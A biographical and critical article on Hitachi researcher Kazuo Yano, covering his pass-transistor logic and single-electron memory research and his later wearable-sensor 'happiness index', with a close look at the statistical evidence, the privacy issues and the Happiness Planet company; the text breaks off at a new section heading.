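# Kazuo Yano: from semiconductor research at Hitachi to the measurement of happiness

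## Education and semiconductor research, 1984 to 2003

Kazuo Yano (矢野和男), a Japanese physicist and engineer, joined the electronics and industrial group Hitachi in 1984. He worked on semiconductors for almost two decades, first on fast logic circuits and then on memory cells that store a bit with a few electrons. According to Hitachi's profile of him, *Kazuo YANO, D.Eng*, his early reputation rests on a circuit style called complementary pass-transistor logic and on the world's first single-electron memories to work at room temperature. In 2003 he changed field and began to record people's behaviour with wearable sensors and to estimate from the data how happy a group of people is. In 2020 he founded Happiness Planet, a company majority-owned by Hitachi.

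Yano was born on October 18, 1959, in Sakata, a port city in northern Japan. He received his bachelor's degree from Waseda University in 1982 and his master's in 1984, then joined the Central Research Laboratory, Hitachi's long-term research laboratory in Kokubunji, Tokyo. He completed his doctorate at Waseda in 1993, while working at Hitachi. *Single-Electron Memory for Giga-to-Tera Bit Storage*, a 1999 survey by Yano, Ishii and colleagues, gives these dates in its biographical note and is the fullest account of his memory research. At Hitachi he first worked on transistors for chips that run at very low temperatures, then moved to logic circuits. From 1991 to 1992 he was a visiting scientist at Arizona State University, where he studied the physics of single-electron transport. His first memory result came in 1993, but he kept publishing on logic circuits until at least 1996.

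### Complementary pass-transistor logic

Most digital chips use CMOS, short for complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor. Their transistors act as switches, with the voltage on the gate terminal controlling whether current can flow between the source and drain terminals. CMOS combines nMOS transistors, which conduct when the gate voltage is high, with pMOS transistors, which conduct when it is low. In an ordinary CMOS circuit, the input signals reach only the gates. A network of pMOS transistors connects the output to the supply voltage when the output should be 1, and a network of nMOS transistors connects it to ground when it should be 0.

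A pass transistor carries one input signal from source to drain while another input switches it on and off. Oklobdzija and Yano explain this in their textbook chapter *Differential and Pass-Transistor CMOS Digital Circuits* with the exclusive-or function (XOR), which gives 1 when its inputs A and B differ. The output equals B when A is 0 and the inverse of B when A is 1, so two transistors are enough, one to pass B and the other to pass its inverse. By passing different signals, the same two transistors can produce any of the 16 possible functions of A and B.

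That small circuit needs both each signal and its inverse. Complementary pass-transistor logic (CPL) carries every signal on two wires, one for its value and one for the inverse, and each block computes its result in both forms. Inversion then adds no delay, because the designer can use the other wire, whereas an ordinary CMOS circuit would need an extra inverter.

CPL also gains speed from lower input capacitance. A signal has to charge the gate of every transistor it controls, and a bigger gate takes longer to charge. Charge carriers in a pMOS transistor are about half as mobile as those in an nMOS transistor, so designers make pMOS transistors about twice as large. An input to an ordinary CMOS circuit must drive both kinds. The logic network in CPL contains only nMOS transistors, so its inputs have less to charge, but it needs twice as many signal wires.

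*A 3.8-ns CMOS 16×16-b multiplier using complementary pass-transistor logic* (1990) describes a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. Yano wrote the paper with Toshiaki Yamanaka, Takashi Nishida, Masayoshi Saito, Katsuhiro Shimohigashi and Akihiro Shimizu. They used CPL for almost the entire critical path (the slowest chain of gates, which sets the circuit's speed). Each multiplication took 3.8 nanoseconds, and the circuit drew 257 milliwatts from a 4-volt supply. The team reported that CPL was twice as fast as conventional CMOS and that the multiplication time was the shortest yet published, even compared with bipolar and gallium arsenide chips. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the time could fall to 2.6 nanoseconds and the power to 60 milliwatts.

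One weakness of the style was that an nMOS transistor passes a 0 at full strength but not a 1. As the output voltage rises towards the supply voltage, the difference between the gate and output voltages shrinks, and the transistor shuts off while the output is still one threshold voltage below the supply. This loss occurs only once, however many transistors are in the chain. But the weakened 1 leaves both transistors in the next inverter partly on, so current runs from supply to ground even when nothing is switching. As Oklobdzija and Yano recount, Hitachi first dealt with this by making transistors with different thresholds on the same chip, which complicated manufacture and made the circuit more sensitive to noise. A later version of CPL used a small feedback inverter to pull the signal back to full voltage. Another Hitachi design, double pass-transistor logic, avoided the loss by putting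 a pMOS transistor in parallel with each nMOS one.

Whether CPL beat CMOS depended a good deal on the circuit. CPL is strongest in XOR gates and multiplexers, which select one of several signals, and adders and multipliers consist largely of these. In a comparison of full adders (circuits that add three bits) presented by Oklobdzija and Yano, CPL was the fastest of five styles. Yano was not a neutral judge, but the comparison's larger limitation is that a full adder is close to the best case for CPL.

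Zimmermann and Fichtner (1997), of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, made this objection with measurements in *Low-power logic styles*. They compared a wider range of logic cells in realistic arrangements, and used more efficient CMOS designs than earlier comparisons had. CMOS outperformed CPL in most cases on speed, area and power. For a 32-bit adder, which should have suited CPL, the CMOS version had less than half the power-delay product (power multiplied by delay, a measure of the energy used per operation). CMOS also tolerated changes in supply voltage and transistor size better, and fitted more easily into the automatic tools for assembling large circuits from standard cells.

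Later results are mixed. In a 2024 master's thesis at the University of Porto, *Comparison of full-adder cell layouts for 90 nm CMOS technology*, Araújo laid out and simulated four kinds of full adder, and the CPL version performed worst. Pass transistors in general have done better in newer manufacturing processes. In *Revisiting Pass-Transistor Logic Styles in a 12nm FinFET Technology Node*, Lappas, Chinazzo and colleagues tested 22 pass-transistor adders against a CMOS reference and found delays up to 49% shorter and energy use up to 48% lower. These best-case figures do not show that CPL in particular performs well. In follow-up work that Chinazzo presented, replacing selected adders in an 8-by-8-bit multiplier cut its power-delay product by 21%, but sensitivity to variations in manufacture, voltage and temperature remained a drawback.

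The twofold speed advantage reported in 1990 did not hold in general, and CMOS remained the better default. Sending signals through the transistor still has uses in arithmetic circuits, where Yano and his colleagues first showed its speed.

### What a single-electron memory is

A conventional memory cell of the 1990s used more than 10,000 electrons to store one bit. A cell that needed only a few electrons could in principle be far smaller and use far less power. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported a projection by researchers in Cambridge that a device the size of a silver dollar might hold a trillion bits and draw a tenth of a watt.

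In their 1999 survey, Yano and colleagues defined a single-electron device as one that uses the Coulomb blockade to move charge with an accuracy of one electron. In the Coulomb blockade, an electron on a very small island repels the next one and keeps it out. The device might move 100 or even 1,000 electrons, so long as it controls the number to within one. The name is misleading because any real device contains an enormous number of electrons, and even a single atom usually contains several. They rejected a definition that required one stored electron to represent one bit as too narrow, because it would exclude most of the interesting effects in the field.

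The group chose memory over logic because single-electron devices can drive only small currents, which makes them poor at sending signals to distant parts of a chip. Logic circuits have to do that constantly. A memory chip needs the new devices only in its storage cells and can use ordinary CMOS for everything else.

### How the cell works

The Hitachi cell is a single transistor with a tiny island of silicon beside its channel, the path along which current flows. A thin energy barrier separates island and channel. Writing and reading go as follows:

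1. The gate voltage rises, and with it the voltage across the barrier. Below a certain value almost nothing crosses.
2. At a critical gate voltage one electron passes from the channel to the island.
3. Its charge lowers the voltage across the barrier, which closes again. This is the Coulomb blockade at work. A second electron can follow only if the gate voltage rises by a further step.
4. When the gate voltage falls again, the barrier keeps the electron on the island. The cell now behaves differently from one that has stored nothing, and that difference is the memory.
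5. The trapped electron repels electrons in the channel, so the transistor needs a higher gate voltage than before to switch on. In other words, its threshold has shifted. To read the cell, a circuit applies a voltage between the old threshold and the new one and measures the current. A large current means an empty island, a small one an occupied island.

Flash memory, the kind in memory cards, also stores charge next to a transistor's channel and reads it as a shift in threshold. Single-electron memory differs in how many electrons it uses and how exactly it controls them. Yano, Ishii and colleagues pointed out in *Room-temperature single-electron memory* (1994) that earlier single-electron memories needed three circuit elements. Putting the island inside the transistor that senses its charge removed the wiring between them. The capacitance of that wiring would have made the signal from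 so small a charge too weak to read.

Heat is the main obstacle. Thermal motion can push extra electrons onto the island, and the blockade stops them only if the energy needed to add an electron is at least comparable to the thermal energy. Adding an electron takes an energy of q²/2C, where q is the charge of an electron and C the capacitance of the island. The thermal energy is kT, Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, or about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature.

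An electrode slightly less than a micrometre across has a capacitance of about one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads). Its charging energy is 0.00008 electronvolts, about 300 times too small for a blockade at room temperature, where the number of electrons on it fluctuates by about 18. It shows a blockade only below about 1 kelvin. Yano and colleagues calculated that their cell could have a capacitance of at most three attofarads (3 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads) to work at room temperature. At that capacitance, the charging energy is about 0.027 electronvolts, just above the thermal energy. This requires an island less than about 10 nanometres across, smaller than the lithography of the time could produce.

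### From one cell to 128 megabits

Instead of making the islands by lithography, the group used a silicon film in which they formed naturally. Hashimoto, a co-author, had worked for years on memory cells that used thin films of polycrystalline silicon, which consists of many small crystal grains, and the laboratory could make these films extremely thin. The film for the 1993 device averaged 3.4 nanometres thick and varied between 1 and 5. In a film this thin, quantum effects raise the energy of electrons wherever the silicon is thinnest. This creates a rugged energy landscape, which the team nicknamed a nanometre Grand Canyon. Current flows through it along a winding path less than 10 nanometres wide, and isolated low-energy pockets beside the path act as storage islands.

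When the researchers swept the gate voltage up to 40 volts and back, the current hardly depended on the direction of the sweep. At 44 volts the threshold jumped by about 10 volts, and at about 56 volts it jumped by another 10. The stored state lasted more than an hour. Thicker films from the same production line showed no such effect, and a simulation with a 10-nanometre island predicted jumps of about 8 volts, close to those measured. The researchers measured the jumps directly but inferred the current paths and pockets, an explanation they called plausible. They also conceded that the device was far from usable.

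Better evidence for the blockade came from a later cell, in which they watched electrons arrive one at a time. In 100 runs, the first electron took an average of 12.9 seconds to arrive. If electrons had arrived independently, the cell would have held two electrons half as often as it held one after that time, but the measured ratio was one sixth. The first electron therefore hindered the second at room temperature, but did not always block it. The data fitted an island capacitance of 1.7 attofarads, which corresponds to a charging energy of about 0.047 electronvolts. This is less than twice the thermal energy, so some leakage through the blockade would be expected.

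In 1996 the group presented an array of 64 cells, eight rows by eight columns. A thinner insulating layer under the gate brought the operating voltage down to 15 volts, from 90 or 100 in earlier devices. Each bit used about five electrons, up from one in the memory described in the 1994 paper, because the team had calculated that a reliable one-gigabit chip with islands of this size would need more than one. It would need about ten electrons per bit, or five if the chip read each cell after writing and repeated the write where necessary.

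Writing took about 10 microseconds, and the researchers estimated that an array could take in data about 100 times as fast as typical flash memory. Katayama, writing from Hitachi's Cambridge laboratory, judged cells of this general type rather slow compared with DRAM, the main working memory of computers, and proposed a different design. The cells kept their data for between an hour and a month, too short for a memory meant to hold data without power, so the chip would have had to refresh them.

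The 128-megabit prototype of 1998 held far more data than earlier prototypes. Its memory cells were stacked in two layers, which doubled the number of bits per unit of area for about 5% more manufacturing steps. Each bit took up 0.145 square micrometres, close to the cell size of an experimental four-gigabit DRAM from the year before, even though the Hitachi chip used larger features of 0.25 micrometres.

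The chip was designed to hold 128 megabits, but much of it did not work. Because of short circuits in the metal wiring, the researchers could measure only a small part of it, and the published signals came from what they called a fortunate portion. On a smaller array without the wiring fault, roughly half the cells carried no current, even on the best wafer. The team traced this to the two-storey design, in which the silicon film had to grow on a vertical wall and came out too thin. Almost all the cells in the flat 64-bit array had worked, apart from differences in their thresholds.

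Those differences may have been the deeper problem. Wasshuber, in *Poly Silicon Structures*, called the Hitachi approach very promising but noted that small changes in grain size unpredictably alter the blockade in semiconductor islands. The randomness that let the group achieve room-temperature operation before lithography could do so also made each cell slightly different from its neighbours. Yano and his colleagues knew this and identified suppressing cell-to-cell variation as the key to a manufacturable device.

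### Priority, awards and what became of the technology

Yano's group did not invent single-electron memory. Nakazato, Blaikie, Cleaver and Ahmed described a working cell in *Single-electron memory* (February 1993). Nakazato and Blaikie were at the Hitachi Cambridge Laboratory, and Cleaver and Ahmed were at Cambridge University. Their circuit distinguished two states by a surplus or shortage of about 100 electrons, and they ran it at 30 millikelvin, a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero. Yano and colleagues credit it as the first device clearly aimed at single-electron memory. By 1992, other researchers had seen single-electron effects at room temperature by holding the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope over a metal particle, but this setup was not a memory.

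The Tokyo group claims to have been the first to combine the two, with a single-electron memory that worked at room temperature. The dates support this, since the comparable devices from other laboratories listed in the 1999 survey appeared in 1995 and 1996. Yano shares the credit with Tomoyuki Ishii, Takashi Hashimoto, Takashi Kobayashi, Fumio Murai and Koichi Seki, who co-wrote the 1994 paper, and with Toshiaki Sano, Toshiyuki Mine and Tokuo Kure, who joined them on later work.

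Rivals soon tried to replace the accidental islands with designed ones. A team that included Stephen Chou defined both the channel and the island by lithography, and the University of Minnesota's *One-Electron Transistor Developed at U of Minnesota* announced that his transistor stored one electron per bit at room temperature. IBM's *Room temperature operation of a quantum dot flash memory* described a device that worked as a memory at room temperature but showed signs of single-electron storage only at 90 kelvin.

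Yano's work won three awards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional body in the field. Hitachi lists the Paul Rappaport Award for 1994, the Lewis Winner Award for 1996 and the Jack Raper Award for 1998. The first is a best-paper prize from the IEEE's Electron Devices Society. The other two are for papers at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, where the group presented the 64-bit array in 1996 and the 128-megabit prototype in 1998.

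The research does not seem to have led to a commercial single-electron memory. In 1999 Yano and colleagues wrote that they were still a long way from gigabit chips, and left open whether the device would shrink any better than DRAM or flash. In Hitachi's technical journal, *ナノメートル時代に向けた半導体素子技術* ("Semiconductor device technology for the nanometre era", 2004) still presented it as a future device. Researchers still study how to control single electrons in silicon, as in NTT's *Using Silicon Transistors to Enable Control and Detection of Single Electrons* (2025). Yano left the field in 2003, as Hitachi withdrew from semiconductors, and turned to sensors and the data they collect.

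## The move to wearable sensors and the measurement of happiness, 2003 to 2019

Hitachi left the chip business by merging its operations with those of its rivals. In December 1999 it combined its DRAM operations with NEC's to form Elpida Memory, and in April 2003 it combined its system chip operations with Mitsubishi Electric's to form Renesas Technology. Yunogami (2009), in *半導体コンソーシアムおよび半導体合弁会社の研究* ("Study on semiconductor consortium and joint company"), writes that Hitachi split its design, process development, production and sales departments in half between the two ventures. Yano stayed at Hitachi, which no longer had the business his research had supported.

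In Dentsu-ho's 2015 interview *Creating 21st-Century Happiness with Big Data*, Yano recalled having to leave the field he knew and look for a new one with his colleagues. Mobile phones were just starting to connect to the internet, and he expected computers to keep shrinking until people wore them. He decided to work on the data that such devices would collect. Until about 2010, he said, people kept asking how long he meant to continue with something that did not look profitable.

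Hitachi's profile of Yano dates his move to wearable sensors to 2003. A later company article, Hitachi's *Pursuit of Organizational and Societal Transformation Starting with Happiness*, dates the start of his wearable work to 2004, as do his colleagues. Both dates may be right if he chose the field in 2003 and the team began work on sensors the following year.

### The badge and the wristband

The team's main instrument was a name badge the size of a credit card, 7 millimetres thick and weighing 34 grams. Employees picked it up from a charger when they arrived and put it back when they left, and the charger sent the day's data to a server. An accelerometer in the badge recorded movement about 50 times a second. Infrared sensors registered any other badge that faced it within three metres, so the researchers knew who had met whom, when and for how long. Infrared beacons in places such as meeting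 rooms and smoking areas could also show where the wearer was.

Watanabe (2015), a member of the team, explains in *ウェアラブルセンサを用いた人間行動分析* ("Human behavior analysis using wearable sensors") how the team interpreted the accelerometer data. Movement below one cycle a second usually meant listening or desk work, one to two cycles meant speaking or typing, and two to three meant walking or talking with gestures. From 2009, Hitachi built a consulting service called Business Microscope on the badge.

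Alex Pentland's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was using similar badges. Pentland held that people reveal much about their state through unconscious bodily behaviour, which he called honest signals. In 2008 his group and Yano's published a joint paper, *Sensible Organizations*, on using sensor data to change how businesses work.

Yano also experimented on himself, using a wristband that at first recorded his movement. Hitachi's *Dr. AI's prescription for happiness and productivity* (2019) says he has tracked his happiness with it since early 2006. That can't be quite right for the early years, because Hitachi began to collect movement data in 2006 but found the link with happiness only in 2014, according to the chronology it gave for an advertising award (Love the Work, 2020).

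### How the happiness index works

The happiness index is Hitachi's estimate of how happy a group is, calculated from patterns in its members' body movement. Company documents often call it the "organizational activation level". Yano, Akitomi and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Happiness Using Wearable Technology*, set out the original method:

1. Software sorts each unit of time into active or inactive. Nodding and typing count as active, as well as walking.
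2. It measures how long each unbroken stretch of activity lasts. This duration is T.
3. It pools the stretches of everyone in the group and counts how many there are of each length.
4. It compares this distribution with a pattern that the team named the 1/T rule. The closer the fit, the higher the index.

Under the 1/T rule, the chance that someone stops moving in the next moment is inversely proportional to how long they have been moving. If that chance is c/T, the share of stretches that last longer than T is proportional to T to the power −c. When c is 1, doubling the duration halves the number of stretches that reach it. Very long stretches are rare but still occur, so a graph of the durations has a long tail, which the team compared to the slope of Mount Fuji. If people stopped at a constant rate, the share would fall exponentially and there would be almost no long stretches. According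 to Yano and colleagues, the graph for unhappy groups drops away like a cliff.

The index measures how much a group's stretches of activity vary in length, not how much its members move. Sales staff who walk all day are far more active than office workers, but they do not score higher for that reason. Two groups can be active for the same number of minutes and get different scores, because one has a broad mixture of short and long stretches and the other does not. In the Dentsu-ho interview, Yano called this mixture the diversity of movement within a group and warned against concluding that moving makes people happy.

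The index also differs from self-reported happiness, since the wearer answers no questions. Yano and colleagues thought questionnaires too subjective and too hard to repeat. But they needed one to show that their pattern was related to happiness, and they chose the CES-D, a standard screening questionnaire for depression. It has 20 items on matters such as sleep, appetite, loneliness and enjoyment, each scored from 0 to 3. The team reversed the scale so that 60 points meant happiest. They admitted that the questionnaire was designed to detect depressive tendencies, but argued that any measure of happiness must at least register the decline that depression brings. That argument is reasonable, but a person without symptoms of depression is not necessarily happy.

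Tsuji, Sato and colleagues (2019), including Yano, describe a newer version of the formula in *行動センシングによる働き方パーソナルアドバイザの設計と試行* ("Design and trial of a personal work-style adviser using behaviour sensing"). They fitted a stretched exponential, whose standard form is exp(−αT^β), to each group's durations, then used regression to predict the group's average stress from the fitted values. More stressed groups had a higher β. This agrees with the earlier version, because the curve approaches the 1/T rule as β falls towards zero and is a plain exponential, with a short tail, at β = 1. This version of the index estimates low stress, which the company labelled happiness.

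### Ten departments

Yano and seven Hitachi colleagues presented the idea to chip designers in June 2015, at a symposium on large-scale integrated circuits. In the abstract of *Profiting from IoT*, they promised a "Wearable Happiness Meter" that could add up the wellbeing of seven billion people, as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had dreamed of doing. *Measuring Happiness Using Wearable Technology*, which the same eight people published in Hitachi's own technical journal that year, gives the sample size and correlation that the abstract omits.

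In ten departments of seven companies, 468 employees wore sensors, producing about 5,000 person-days of data. Across the departments, the correlation between the index and the average questionnaire score was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Yano's 2016 talk, *How AI Revolutionalizes Businesses*, gives the figure as 0.94.

This result draws on five billion accelerometer readings, but the correlation is calculated from only ten data points, one per department. The standard method (Fisher's transformation) gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.69 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be anywhere from strong to nearly perfect. Yano and colleagues put the probability of such a result by chance at less than one in a million. With ten independent points, it is about one in 6,000. Getting below one in a million with the same correlation would take about 16 departments.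 One in 6,000 is still small, so chance is not the main concern.

A larger weakness is how the team arrived at the index. They describe searching a vast store of data for a hidden signal. A pattern chosen because it fits ten departments will usually fit the next ten less well, and the paper describes no test on new departments. The 2019 formula has the same weakness because Tsuji and colleagues estimated its three constants from ten groups. With so few groups, two movement measures unrelated to stress would still appear to explain 22% of the variation on average.

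The departments also differed in ways other than mood. A job that forces people to stop and start at fixed intervals could both shorten their stretches of activity and make them unhappy, even if neither effect caused the other. Yano and colleagues state that the index captures something independent of job and position, but they report no analysis that separates it from those factors.

A correlation of 0.92 between departments is also compatible with a weak one between individuals, because each point averages about 47 people and averaging removes most of the differences between them. Hitachi's *Workstyle advice from AI helping to raise workplace happiness* (2017) is careful to state that the technology measures the average for a person and the colleagues nearby, not the happiness of the individual. Yano's own wristband readings are harder to reconcile with that statement.

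### The call-centre study

Hitachi's evidence that happier groups perform better began with telephone sales. In *Resting Time Activeness Determines Team Performance in Call Centers*, Watanabe, Fujita and colleagues (2012) studied staff who rang potential customers. The paper won the best paper award at that year's ASE/IEEE Social Informatics conference. Hitachi's *Business Microscope identifies key factors affecting Call Center performance* (2012) names the partner as Moshi Moshi Hotline, a call-centre company.

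Watanabe later described the design. Two centres sold the same internet service. At one, 51 people wore badges for 29 days in late 2011, and 79 people did the same at the other in early 2012. Beacons on the desks distinguished work from breaks. For each day, the researchers calculated the share of time people spent moving at two cycles a second or more, roughly the level of lively conversation, and compared it with orders per hour.

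The second centre took 0.71 orders an hour and the first 0.51. Activity during work was about the same at both, but breaks were much livelier at the second. Each centre also took more orders on days with livelier breaks, with correlations of 0.38 at the first and 0.37 at the second. These correlations are modest, with break activity accounting for about 14% of the day-to-day variation in orders. Activity during work showed no significant correlation at either centre, though at the second it reached 0.28, which is hardly distinguishable from 0.37 over 29 days. The claim that activity matters during breaks but not during work is therefore better supported at the first centre than at the second.

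Watanabe acknowledged that none of this established cause, so the team tried an experiment. Staff normally took breaks one at a time. Reorganising the whole of the second centre had proved impractical, so for the last week there, only four men in their twenties and thirties took their breaks together. The team expected people of similar age to have more to talk about. Compared with the previous three weeks, the men's contacts became much more closely knit, their activity during breaks rose from 0.32 to 0.35, and their orders rose 13%, from 0.77 to 0.87 an hour.

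Results from four men in one week, with no comparison team, are weak evidence. A good week for the product, or the novelty of being in an experiment, could have produced the same figures. By 2019 Hitachi was describing the result as the positive impact of letting people of the same generation take breaks together, without mentioning that there were only four of them.

The study measured the amount of movement during breaks, which Yano insists is different from the happiness index. He and his colleagues added the index later, in the 2015 paper, and reported that orders were 34% higher on days when it was above average. That comparison pools 58 daily results from the two centres. The second centre outsold the first by 39% over the whole period, so if most of the high-index days came from there, the 34% could largely reflect the difference between the two workplaces.

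The sample size is also uncertain. The 2015 paper lists 215 participants, while Watanabe reports 130. The paper's total of 6,235 person-days is exactly 215 times 29. Since many employees worked part time and the mix of staff changed daily, this looks like a nominal total rather than a count of the days people wore the badge.

The simpler finding about conversation has some support. *Exploring Relationship between Face-to-Face Interaction and Team Performance Using Wearable Sensor Badges* (Watanabe, Ishibashi and Yano, 2014) found that calls handled per hour rose with face-to-face contact in inbound call centres, and that encouraging contact raised performance. Pentland's team had found something similar at an American bank, where staff who talked more outside formal meetings dealt with calls faster. Talking to colleagues may well help call-centre staff, whether or not the durations of their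 movements follow the 1/T rule.

### Where the 27% came from

In 2019 Hitachi wrote that a happy workforce could deliver a sales uplift of 27%. The figure comes from a trial held from June to October 2016 with about 600 people in 26 of the group's own sales departments. Staff wore badges and received daily advice from a smartphone app. In the next quarter, October to December, departments whose happiness index had risen during the trial beat their order targets by 11% on average, while departments whose index had fallen missed theirs by 16%. The 27% is the gap between these two results. Hitachi did not report that any department's sales rose by 27% because its staff became happier.

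The reported number changed in Hitachi's later publicity. A case study by the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD, 2018) includes only the favourable half of the result, that order targets were "surpassed by 11%". According to the 2020 award entry, the trial increased happiness "while boosting successful project bids by 27%".

Tsuji and colleagues, who describe the same trial in more detail, asked all 26 departments to use the app and had no control group. They compared departments by how long people looked at the app, which averaged just under two minutes a week. The following month, the index rose by 1.7 points in departments where people looked longer and by 0.4 in those where they looked less. Departments with more interest in such an app may have differed in other ways, and the researchers could not tell whether anyone had followed the app's advice on purpose.

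Reverse causation is a serious possibility. Yano and colleagues wrote that a year-long budgeting cycle often determines business orders. A sales team could know by late summer that autumn orders would be strong, and be happier as a result. The index would then predict orders, as Hitachi found, without causing them. The staff also wore their badges only in the office, although they saw building relationships with customers as their real work.

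Yano answers the general objection by arguing that happiness comes before success. He and his colleagues cite the psychologist Sonja Lyubomirsky for the claim that success and health contribute only 10% to happiness, while happy people are more likely to become successful and healthy. But that claim is about people's lives as a whole, and it does not rule out that a department is happier when orders are coming in.

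Yano has a better answer to the complaint that contented workers grow lazy. He argues that comfort is close to boredom, and that people are happy when they have a task that is difficult but within reach. In the 2016 trial, departments with a higher index gave more positive answers about delegated authority and willingness to take on challenges. This is evidence against the idea that idleness raises the index, but it doesn't show whether the authority, the mood or the results came first.

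### Acting on the index

Even if the index tracks happiness and happiness improves results, a manager who wants to use the index has to know what will raise it, and whatever raises it must also raise happiness. Hitachi's app looked for behaviour that might raise the index by splitting each person's day into many small measures, such as morning conversations with a particular colleague, and testing them all against the group's index. A search like this finds chance correlations as well as real ones, and Tsuji and colleagues describe no check on new data before the app gave advice based on its findings.

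They gave more thought to making people believe the advice. They designed the app to act first as a measuring instrument, then as a fortune-teller and finally as a mentor. At the fortune-teller stage, it showed users something about themselves that they would recognise, to win their trust. Of ten people interviewed afterwards, some had become curious about their habits and had shown the app to colleagues. Others found the advice stressful when it clashed with their priorities, or could not see why it should work. The team concluded that the app still fell short as a mentor.

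Yano and colleagues also suggested running a building's air conditioning to maximise the occupants' happiness, and using the index when deciding promotions and assessing leaders. They reported that a development team's index two months into a project predicted sales five years later, but left out the details for lack of space. Yano answers the objection that a remedy from one workplace may fail in another by arguing that this is why companies should keep measuring. The best action, he says, varies with the place and the season, while happiness is a value that applies everywhere. His argument works only if the index means the same thing everywhere, and data from ten departments are weak evidence that it does.

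Almost all of this research comes from Hitachi, which sells the service and had more than 20 corporate customers for it by 2017. Outside researchers have used the badge, for example to record contacts among intensive-care staff in *Correlation Between the Social Network Structure and Well-Being of Health Care Workers*, but no independent team seems to have repeated the comparison between the index and happiness questionnaires. A convincing test would fix the formula in advance, apply it to several dozen new groups, and assign the advice at random.

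### Privacy at work

When Hitachi launched the sensor commercially, the news report *In Japan, happiness is... wearable sensors?* (2015) said the device would let bosses know whether their employees were "secretly bored". Dentsu-ho asked Yano about privacy later that year. He called it an important issue but felt the discussion was a bit premature, and thought it unbalanced to dwell on the concerns before working out what the data could do. He compared the sensors to company mobile phones, which employees at first resented as a leash but society came to accept once the benefits were clear.

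A phone is useful to the person who carries it, while the badge mainly provides information to the employer, which weakens the comparison between them. An employee whose manager asks for volunteers may not feel free to refuse. For values to adjust to a technology, people have to be able to object while it is still new.

Hitachi's main safeguard is that it reports on groups. Yano and colleagues add that its service contracts include terms on personal information and security. But as CDRinfo explained at the launch, the system calculates a figure for each person and then averages them, so individual figures still exist. The record of who met whom is also personal. The movement data may be even more sensitive. Tsuji and colleagues trace the index partly to research by Toru Nakamura, who found that the durations of activity differ between healthy people and patients with depression. If the method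 works as well as Hitachi hopes, an employer with the individual data may have clues to its employees' mental health; otherwise, it is judging them by an unreliable measure.

### The book, appointments and honours

Yano described the work for a general audience in *The Invisible Hand of Data*, which the Tokyo publisher Soshisha issued in July 2014. It covers his wristband, the call centre and an experiment in a retail store. The book service BookVinegar named it one of the year's ten best business books in Japan, and Chinese, Korean and English translations followed.

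Yano was Hitachi's corporate chief scientist by 2015, and by 2016 he was also a corporate officer and director of the company's artificial intelligence laboratory. In 2018 he became a Hitachi Fellow, a senior rank for distinguished researchers. He also taught at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, where he was a professor in the graduate school by 2015 and later a visiting professor.

Hitachi lists two awards from this period: the 2007 MBE Erice Prize, for work on mind, brain and education, and the 2012 conference prize for the call-centre paper. By 2015 Yano was also a Fellow of the IEEE, which had honoured his memory research in the 1990s.

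## Happiness Planet and Yano's present roles

Hitachi moved its happiness work into a separate company, Happiness Planet, on July 20, 2020, with Yano as chairman and chief executive. The work had previously been a project in Hitachi's Future Investment Division, which already had a smartphone app called Happiness Planet. The company started with capital of 990 million yen and an address on the grounds of the Central Research Laboratory, where Yano's career began. Hitachi owns most of the shares, and other companies own the rest. Hitachi's *Established a New Company based on "Dejima" approach* (2020) names two business partners but does not say whether either bought shares. The advertising group Dentsu was to help start a global happiness movement, and Otsuka Corporation, which used the app with its own staff, was to help reach smaller firms.

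Yano calls the company a "Dejima", after the artificial island in Nagasaki where Japan's rulers confined Dutch traders while the country was largely closed to Europeans. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, recommends that large firms create such outposts. In a conversation that Hitachi published after the founding, Yano argued that old companies accumulate rules based on past successes until everything flows down the hierarchy and nothing flows back up, like a body with arteries but no veins. An outpost whose leader has real authority can move as fast as a start-up and still draw on the parent's resources.

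This gave the business some independence but did not make the research independent. Hitachi, or people who work for both companies, produced most of the published evidence on Happiness Planet's products.

### How the app works

Tsuji, Sato and colleagues, in *Happiness Planet*, describe the app as it was in 2020. An employee's day with it went like this:

1. The department's current goal, which managers derive from the company's objectives, appears at the top of the screen.
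2. In the morning the employee picks an action from a list. Some are easy, such as smiling when greeting colleagues. Others are harder, such as presenting to customers with overseas business in mind.
3. The employee adds a comment for teammates to read. In an example from Hitachi (2021), someone stuck on a customer proposal plans to ask a colleague for ideas, and reports in the evening what came of it.
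4. The phone stays in the employee's pocket, where its accelerometer records movement. The app turns the recording into a daily score.
5. Teammates can send anonymous thanks, and users earn points.

Hitachi calls the score the social happiness index. It grew out of the happiness index, but Tsuji and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how positive someone's relations with colleagues are, not how happy that person feels. In slides from 2021, Yano supported the score with the correlation between group averages from the ten departments studied earlier. The same year, Hitachi (2021) and the insurer Sompo Japan announced a trial to test whether the score could also measure a user's own happiness. About 60 working mothers of preschool children were to run the app for three hours a day outside work, for two weeks, and answer questions about their activities and feelings.

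Managers use a website with a "psychological weather chart" that shows how each subordinate is getting on as sun, cloud or rain, with the trend over time. Another page plots departments by psychological capital, a questionnaire measure explained below, and psychological safety, or how free people feel to voice opinions and concerns. In one example, the finance and administration departments' positions on this map worsened after the company introduced remote work, and Tsuji and colleagues concluded that these departments should get help first.

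Only the employee can see their own daily score. Managers see scores combined by department or by type of action. The weather chart weakens this safeguard by giving managers a number for each employee, which combines the scores of that employee's close colleagues and so depends on other people's movements. Managers also see which actions employees choose and can use them when giving recognition and rewards. That gives employees a reason to choose actions that will look good.

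In May 2022 the company launched a subscription version, Happiness Planet Gym, which puts more weight on messages between colleagues. Kawabata (2023) explains in *The People of Hitachi* that each morning the user gets one of 16 themes at random, such as relying on the people around you, and responds in up to 20 characters. The user's two teammates reply with encouragement, and the app changes the three-person teams every week. The Japanese announcement of a 2022 trial includes a sample exchange in which an employee resolves to get through the test items for a new version. Her manager answers that such patient testing lets them offer the service with confidence, and a colleague wishes her luck with a laborious job.

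About 130 companies had adopted this version by early 2023. In another conversation published by Hitachi, Yano claimed that people who write at least 20 characters each morning about positive things to do become dramatically happier within a few weeks. He did not describe the experiment. Kawabata gave 20 characters as the maximum, so the two were presumably talking about different versions of the exercise.

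### Four features of happy organisations

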